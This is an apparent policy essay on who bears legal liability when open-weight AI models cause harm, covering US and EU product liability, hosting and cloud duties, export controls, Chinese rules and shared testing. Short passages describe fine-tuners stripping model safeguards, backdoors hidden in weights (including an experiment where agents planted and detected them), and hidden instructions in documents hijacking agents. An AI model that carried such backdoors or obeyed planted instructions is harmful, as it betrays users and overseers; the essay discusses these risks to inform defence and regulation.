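Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. The defect may be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. The difference from negligence is often smaller than it sounds, because many courts judge a design by whether a safer alternative was available at a reasonable cost.

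American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a teenage boy, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product. The ruling came at an early stage, and the parties have since agreed to settle. In cases about social media, a federal judge in California treated some features of the platforms as products. A California state court decided that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

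In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) sees product liability as one of the most promising ways to deal with harm from AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey now argue that no single rule will work for every use, and that courts should apply negligence to some harms and product liability or strict liability to others.

Even if weights are a product, product liability covers only commercial sale and distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly doesn't apply to a developer that publishes a model without commercial motives. If the developer publishes the model to sell more of something else, he thinks a court might treat the release as commercial. By that reasoning, a university's free model would not be subject to product liability, but NVIDIA's or Amazon's might be. All three could still be sued for negligence.

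### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't mention model weights on their own, and it excludes mere information and source code, so a developer could argue that a weights file isn't a product until someone builds a system around it. A court might well reject that argument, since the weights determine what the finished system does.

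The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Uploading software to a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market, but the Directive does cover products that businesses supply free of charge. A university that publishes a model for research should qualify for the exclusion. Moonshot AI has a weak claim to it, since it restricts commercial use of Kimi K3 and sells access to the model. Alibaba's Apache-licensed Qwen models are a harder case, because the licence is free but the publisher is a business that sells cloud services.

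Suppose a charity publishes a free model, and a company builds it into an app that summarises prescriptions. The app writes "milligrams" instead of "micrograms", and a patient takes a thousand times the right dose. The company, not the charity, is liable for the defect in the model. If a commercial developer had published the model, the patient could claim the full amount from either business. Both would remain fully liable even if a nurse should have noticed the mistake.

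The law also makes it easier for the patient to prove her case. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as the app did. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

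These rules would do much less for the stroke patient. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The Directive's introduction links such use to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. Breaking into a hospital isn't lawful, so a model that helps with it may not be defective. The hospital can't claim, because the Directive compensates only people. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all.

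Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. A hobbyist who strips a model of its safeguards and gives it away would usually escape this liability, since he isn't doing business. A modification counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and a permissive licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this could leave a commercial developer liable for defects that strangers introduce. The lawmakers probably didn't intend that, as they wanted outsiders who change a product to be liable for the result, but a court will have to decide.

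The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can. States may not make the rules stricter or looser overall, but they have some choice about whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The same faulty model might therefore lead to compensation in one country and not in another.

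Models on the EU market before that date, including the original Kimi K3, remain covered by the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

### Whom could the stroke patient sue?

| Defendant | Negligence claim in the United States | What she would struggle to prove | Claim under the EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unnecessary, because he did the harm on purpose | Who he is | None, but national law on deliberate harm applies |
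| Cloud company | It offered a model without safeguards and didn't screen requests or watch for abuse | That screening would have stopped this customer | Possible, if the model counts as defective |
| Fine-tuner | He removed the safeguards and published the result | Who he is, and that the attacker couldn't have done the same himself | Unlikely, unless he acted commercially |
| Developer | It published the model without checking what it could do once someone removed the safeguards | That a check would have changed the decision, and that no other model would have served | Possible only if the release was commercial and the defect already existed |

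The cloud company looks like the best target for a lawsuit. It had the logs, dealt with the attacker directly, and could have closed his account. It also chose a version of the model that someone had deliberately made less safe. The developer is a harder target, but it may have far more money than a small cloud company, which gives lawyers a reason to sue it too.

How much the developer pays depends on state law. Suppose the patient loses $4 million, and a jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the attacker, 15 per cent to the cloud company, 10 per cent to the fine-tuner and 5 per cent to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $200,000. Where defendants are jointly liable, the patient can collect the full $4 million from the developer, which must then try to recover the rest from people it may never find.

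Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The cloud company therefore couldn't use that defence in California, even if the model had attacked the hospital without anyone telling it to.

### Lawsuits over open models

Most American lawsuits over injuries from AI concern chatbots that companies run themselves. The most important injury case about open weights involves Stability AI, which publishes the Stable Diffusion image models. In July 2026, plaintiffs added the company to a suit against Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Three teenagers from Tennessee say that someone used a phone app built on Stability AI's models to turn photographs of them into sexual images.

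The chain resembles the one in the hospital case, with a developer, an app maker, a criminal and victims who never dealt with the developer. The claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, says the plaintiffs are also suing under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation claim damages. The statute could matter because courts are reluctant to compensate emotional harm in ordinary negligence cases. The lawyers want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs have been misused in this way through apps built on Stability AI's models.

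The plaintiffs focus on decisions Stability AI made before release. According to CyberScoop, they allege that the company published Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the model's training data included abuse images. Version 2 came with a filter on sexual training data, which some users resented. The plaintiffs allege that the company loosened its restrictions in later versions to win users back. Stability AI says it has robust safeguards and calls any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority "categorically wrong".

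If the allegations are true, they are strong evidence of breach, because a company that has already used a filter can't easily claim that filtering was impossible. Causation is more doubtful. The plaintiffs will need to show which version of the model the app used and that a better filter would have prevented these images, even though app makers can retrain a published model.

Stability AI has also faced a copyright suit from artists, *Andersen v. Stability AI*. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), the judge dismissed part of the suit and let the rest continue. He said that whether Stability had infringed copyright directly or induced others to infringe depended partly on how other people used the model. Copyright has its own rules on helping others break the law, so the case offers little guidance on liability for personal injury,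 but it shows that a court may consider what happens to a model after publication.

### Why a licence waiver doesn't bind the patient

Nearly every open licence includes a liability waiver. The MIT licence, for example, provides the software "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any claim or damages. A waiver applies only between the developer and whoever accepts the licence, so a patient who is harmed by the model but never accepted the licence hasn't given up any rights.

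Courts have sometimes set such terms aside even for a buyer. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), a man crashed his new car when the brakes failed, injuring himself and his sister. The dealer had limited its liability in the sales contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* quotes the California Supreme Court's ruling that this limit was "immaterial" because strict liability didn't depend on the contract. The EU's Directive also forbids any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

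Waivers still matter between businesses. Choi explains that since the mid-1990s American courts have mostly left software losses to contract law, especially when the loss is only financial. If a cloud company has to compensate a patient harmed by a model, the licence may therefore stop it from recovering the money from the developer. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns that companies running open models themselves may not get the indemnities (promises to cover a customer's legal costs) that many hosted services offer. These companies may have to spend some of the money they save by using a free model on insurance.

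### Safe harbours and stricter liability

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes an antitrust safe harbour for AI laboratories that want to work together on security threats and distillation. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

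This safe harbour concerns antitrust law, so it would not protect a developer from the patient's claim. But the developer could cite the independent evaluation in defending the case, as evidence that it took reasonable care. The evaluation is the best part of the plan because it comes before release. The schedule is riskier, because a laboratory that must publish by a deadline to keep its antitrust protection will want a favourable result before then. The evaluators should therefore not depend on the laboratory for future work.

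Other proposals would protect developers from injury claims directly. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer-rights group, discussed a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing. The 1996 federal statute on food donation is a useful precedent. It protects people who donate food in good faith to charities, unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm deliberately. Similar protection would suit a university or a volunteer who fine-tunes a small model. It is harder to justify for a company that publishes a powerful model to sell chips, because the company can afford testing and insurance.

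Some want developers to bear more liability for what others do with their models. AI Frontiers, which opposes this trend, lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the places where lawmakers have tried to codify or expand that liability. Weil favours strict liability for harm caused by models' most dangerous abilities, similar to the rule for people who use explosives. This would spare injured people from having to prove carelessness, and developers would have to take account of risks that no test had revealed.

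Under a general rule of strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had done nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches a beginner to program so well that he later manages to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. The developer would be liable, even though the same lessons had helped thousands of honest students. This objection to strict liability is especially strong for open models, because their developers receive so little of the benefit that others get from them.

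Weil's narrower rule avoids that example, but it doesn't fit existing American law well. Courts have generally applied the explosives rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and the Restatement excludes activities in common use. If many developers published models that were good at hacking, publishing one might eventually count as common, and the rule would stop applying as the danger became widespread.

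Any form of liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems, since a worrying test result may later be used as evidence against them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of relying on lawsuits alone. It may be a little less serious for open models, because outsiders can test the published weights and find problems the developer chose not to look for. But this testing can happen only after release, so a safe harbour from liability should never protect a developer that skipped testing beforehand.

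## Can duties fall on hosts, cloud providers and foreign developers?

The developer's tests end when it publishes the weights, and the patient can sue only after the attack has injured her. Between publication and injury, other companies store the model, run it for customers and build it into products. If responsibility follows control, as Buytaert argues, each of these companies should have duties too.

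*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) suggests separate measures for developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, developed the guidance with GitHub. The guidance is voluntary, so governments would have to decide which measures to require. They would also have to decide what to do about developers abroad, who publish most of the leading open models.

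### What hosting sites can do

Hugging Face's content policy forbids malware, sexual material involving children, and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, among other things. The site scans uploads for malicious code, lets authors restrict who may download a model, and can disable models. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Linford (2026) notes in *AI backdoors meet their match as agents read inside models* that in late November 2026 the site disabled five models containing hidden malware.

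Malware of this kind is usually ordinary malicious code packed into a model file. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find, because it consists of numbers that look like the rest and makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Linford also describes an experiment in which Claude agents inserted such backdoors by editing weights directly, for under $30, and an agent then caught every one. If detection works as well against criminals who are trying to evade it, hosts could scan for backdoors too.

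Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that developers have altered to remove refusals, so it evidently doesn't treat this as a breach of its rules. The law rarely requires it to act on these models either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content, but not to search everything they store. A model without refusals is usually not illegal in itself, so a complaint about one may not identify anything illegal for the host to act on. Lawmakers who want hosts to remove such models would first have to say which ones are dangerous enough to remove.

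Requiring hosts to test every upload would be unworkable. If a basic safety test cost $50, testing Hugging Face's three million models would cost $150 million. Testing only the 3,000 most downloaded would cost $150,000 and cover most of what people use. A host could also require uploaders to name the parent model and licence, and warn people who downloaded a faulty version while logged in. These duties suit a large company better than a volunteer who keeps a few files on a university server.

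Removing a model from one site doesn't eliminate it. Copies of GPT-4chan stayed available on the Internet Archive. After the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported that July. People in mainland China, where Hugging Face has been unreachable since 2023, routinely get models from mirror sites or from ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site. ModelScope must follow Chinese law, which requires platforms to stop the spread of material the state prohibits, but an American or European removal order would have little force there.

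A host can automatically block re-uploads of an identical file, though changing a single weight defeats a simple check. Removal still makes a model harder to find and to trust, since an unofficial copy may carry malware. This probably deters a teenager looking for a tool to make fake sexual images of a classmate more than it deters a professional hacker.

### Cloud providers and the cost of hardware

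Storing a large model is cheap. An ordinary hard drive can hold Kimi K3. Running it is much harder, because the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. A common type of data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of it, and K3's weights take up 1,560, so just holding them takes 20 such chips:

| Model | Size of the weights | Chips needed to hold them | Who could run it privately |
|---|---|---|---|
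| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 4 GB | A small part of one | Anyone with a decent laptop |
| 120 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 60 GB | 1 | A small company or a keen hobbyist |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,560 GB | 20 | An organisation with its own data centre, or a cloud customer |

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware. Most attackers therefore have to run these models through a cloud provider, which gives the provider a chance to stop them. The provider has no such chance when an attacker runs a model on a laptop.

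Cloud companies sell two different services. Some run the model themselves and sell access to it, so they can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts. Others rent out machines on which customers install whatever they like. These companies know who is paying and how many chips each customer uses, but often can't see which model is running. An attacker could rent 24 chips at, say, $2.50 an hour each for a full week for about $10,000, which a gang expecting a million-dollar ransom can afford.

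Rules for companies that sell access to models could therefore require screening and logs, while rules for companies that rent out machines would have to rely on checking who the customer is. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The reporting requirement applied to training, but an attacker who downloads a finished model only needs to run it. A rule aimed at misuse of open models could require identity checks for anyone renting more than, for example, 16 advanced chips at once, which would exempt most students and small companies.

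Screening can hinder defenders. A strictly filtered open model in the cloud would have helped Hugging Face's investigators no more than the closed models did. Providers would need a quick way to approve security teams, preferably before an emergency.

Attackers can also use stolen accounts or a provider in another country, and the hardware barrier is likely to shrink. If developers halved the size of model needed for a given ability every year, an ability that now takes a 1,560-gigabyte model would take a 98-gigabyte one after four years, which fits in the memory of an expensive desktop computer. Checks on cloud customers can therefore protect against the abilities of today's largest models for several years, but not permanently.

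### Product builders: permissions, logs and approval

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that sorts referral letters and is built on an open model. The company that built the agent decides whether it can read one folder or every patient record, and whether it can delete files, send email or change a prescription. The model's original developer couldn't make those decisions, because it doesn't know the hospital exists.

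The most useful duty is to give an agent only the permissions its job requires. If the agent can only read letters and suggest a department, a hidden instruction in a letter or a fault in the model can do little damage. Logs should record what the agent did, which model version it used, and who approved each important step. They don't prevent harm, but they let the hospital reconstruct what happened, as Hugging Face's investigators did after a break-in at the company.

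Human approval works only if people have time to think. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and a clerk has to approve every one, the clerk will soon click "yes" without reading. It would be better to ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, such as when deleting a record, which might happen five times a day.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and automatic logs for high-risk systems, whether the model inside is open or closed. But the Omnibus moved the main deadlines for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery. These duties would prevent accidents and make honest companies' products harder to hijack, but they would not stop an attacker who builds his own agent and gives it every permission it can use.

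### Why export controls miss published weights

An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. In 2024 the NTIA's *Policy Approaches* listed controls on widely available weights as one way the US government could restrict open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints".

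American export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can obtain and share without restriction. The Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it introduced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since restricting them would have achieved little when a more capable model was free to download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

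Even without the legal exclusion, an export control would be the wrong tool for a Chinese model, because the weights enter the United States from abroad. Officials also have no shipment to stop once a file is on thousands of computers in dozens of countries.

A hosted model is much easier to restrict. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a possible way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The day after the order, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any company in any country could run on its own hardware.

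The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere. The episode still shows how quickly an order can work when one company controls the model.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Mayer Brown (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. If courts decide that it doesn't, the government will have less power over hosted models too.

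Regulators could also act before a model is published. The exclusion for published software is a regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it, as it has for some encryption software, and then require American developers to get a licence before publishing a very capable model. That would revive the free-speech arguments from *Bernstein*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any such licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

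The obvious chokepoint for Chinese developers is the chips they train on. Chip controls can slow down the next model but can't affect one that is already out, and they have to cover computing power rented abroad as well as chips shipped to China. They may also give Chinese developers another reason to release models openly. Webster notes that Chinese companies with few chips struggle to serve customers while training new models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers.

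### What has Washington threatened or done?

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, opposed export controls on open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But on 22 July 2026 he accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale to make Kimi K3, and of getting restricted NVIDIA chips through Thailand. The same day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to stealing intellectual property.

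A Moonshot executive had already denied distillation the day before and credited the model's own architecture. Several researchers also questioned whether Fable had been available long enough before K3 was finished for distillation on that scale. ComplexDiscovery, the source for these details, reported at the end of July that officials had made threats but had not restricted Chinese open models. The Commerce Department was reportedly investigating Moonshot's access to chips. Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary review of new models, expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) thinks the review is less voluntary than it looks, because the government can threaten companies with immediate export controls.

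The two measures Bessent threatened would work differently. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would mainly stop companies from sending it American chips and other controlled goods. An American who downloads K3 sends Moonshot nothing, so the download could remain legal. Sanctions could forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot, including signing agreements with it. K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, so the large American cloud companies would then probably have to drop it. Sanctions on Z.ai would probably have less effect, because its GLM-5.2 is MIT-licensed and requires no such agreement.

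### Would a ban stop criminals?

On the day of Kratsios's accusation, nearly 200 start-ups organised as the Little Tech Association asked President Trump not to ban Chinese open models. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and strengthen a few large American providers. Uren (2026) adds in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that a ban would take away a tool American defenders need, and cites the Hugging Face investigation.

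An article in Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews will have no force unless governments can also ban the models that fail. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's reply that an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". An article in Just Security makes a similar objection to export limits on open models, saying they would probably be porous. It argues instead for deciding how to release each model based on its dangers.

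Peng is right about a criminal who already has the file and the hardware to run it. A rule on downloads won't deter someone who is planning to break into a hospital. But he overlooks criminals who rely on the cloud. If a ban forced American cloud companies to stop running a very large model, these criminals would have to find a foreign provider, set up their own copy or use something weaker. Some would manage it, and others would give up or make mistakes that get them caught. The ban would achieve almost nothing for a small model.

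A ban would therefore make most sense for a model that is both dangerous and too large for most people to run privately. Even then, it might hurt lawful users more than criminals. Officials could let vetted security teams keep using the model, or require cloud companies to check customers and screen requests instead of dropping the model. I expect the second option to give most of the protection of a ban with less harm to lawful users.

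Instead of a ban, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes competing by having the government commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. This could give lawful users a safer alternative from developers whom American rules can reach. But attackers will choose whichever model helps them most, so a safer American model reduces the danger from them only if Chinese developers adopt its safeguards or stop publishing more dangerous models.

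### What China requires, and what it only recommends

China is best placed to stop Chinese models before publication. Webster says the government certainly has the power to do so, through legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also have reasons to like open release, since it wins Chinese companies attention and investment, gets people abroad to build on their technology, and may bring business to Chinese cloud services.

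In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise that open model releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi's next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China without being traced. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger.

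China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures, in force since August 2023. They cover companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and require some of those services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Publishing weights doesn't by itself trigger these rules, so a laboratory that does only that may have no duties under them. Moonshot has duties because it runs a chatbot. In American and European law, by contrast, publishing a model counts as deploying or supplying it.

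A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets more detailed requirements for services. It took effect in November 2025 and is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, indicates.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the newest of these documents. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued it on 14 September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework lists two risks specific to open models. People can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders struggle to audit their safety rules and users can't adjust them.

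TC260 rates a system's risk by where people use it, how widely they use it and how capable it is. It gives separate guidance to model developers, application builders, operators and users, much as the Partnership on AI does. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. An official at the internet regulator's data centre told the broadcaster that there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or weak safeguards.

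A developer can ignore the framework without breaking the law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. A recommendation from a body close to the regulator probably carries more weight in China than in the United States, because companies in China depend heavily on official goodwill, but outsiders can't easily tell how much private pressure officials apply.

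Chinese courts also impose some liability. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so an injured person must show more than harm. In its commentary, the court says that developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. This resembles American negligence law, and a Chinese developer that skipped obvious tests might be liable.

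Uren cites reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open models. Beijing already keeps a list of technologies that companies need a licence to export, and it added recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, during the dispute over TikTok. A Chinese licensing rule could stop the weights before anyone downloads them, which no American ban can do. It would also let Beijing decide which foreigners get the models, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

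### Could the United States and China share tests?

Neither the United States nor China seems ready for a global regulator. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that twenty countries and the EU asked the United Nations in September 2026 for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance, but that neither the United States nor China joined them. Kratsios then told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. Yet the two countries opened talks on AI safety that same week, according to *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026), and Xi visited the White House.

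Two governments could agree on a shared test without creating a regulator or handing over unpublished weights. Each would test its own companies' models before release, using the same tasks, assumed attacker and passing score, and publish the results. Once the weights were public, the other country could repeat the test. Open models suit such an agreement unusually well because cheating would be easy to discover. But by then it would be too late to undo the release, so the agreement would depend on each government caring about being caught.

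The two sides would also have to agree on statistical details such as the number of attempts. Suppose the limit is 10 successful attacks in 100 attempts, and a model's true success rate is 8 per cent. With 100 attempts, one country could easily count 5 successes and the other 11 by chance, and each might accuse the other of cheating. With 2,000 attempts, both results would usually fall between 7 and 9 per cent.

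Hacking would be a difficult place to start because both governments use it for espionage, and a good test can reveal which methods and weaknesses its designers know about. A shared test of whether AI models help with pandemic viruses looks more promising, since an outbreak would threaten both countries and neither could reliably aim it at the other. They would still have to keep the most dangerous test questions secret from everyone else.

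Hedlin thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be easier if both countries had leading open models. At present, limits on open release would fall mostly on Chinese companies, and Beijing could see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple them. He compares sharing methods for making open models safer to the nuclear safety help the United States gave the Soviet Union and later Russia. The comparison is reasonable for safeguards, because neither side loses by sharing them, but less so for limits on release, because companies would lose customers.

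Specialists share some common ground. Z.ai helped write a framework with red lines for open releases, and delayed GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) finds that China's AI industry is having more trouble treating safety as a secondary concern. American officials have already tested several Chinese models after release without needing China's permission. As a modest first step, the American and Chinese governments could compare results on a model both have already downloaded. This would show whether their testers can agree before either country has to delay a release.
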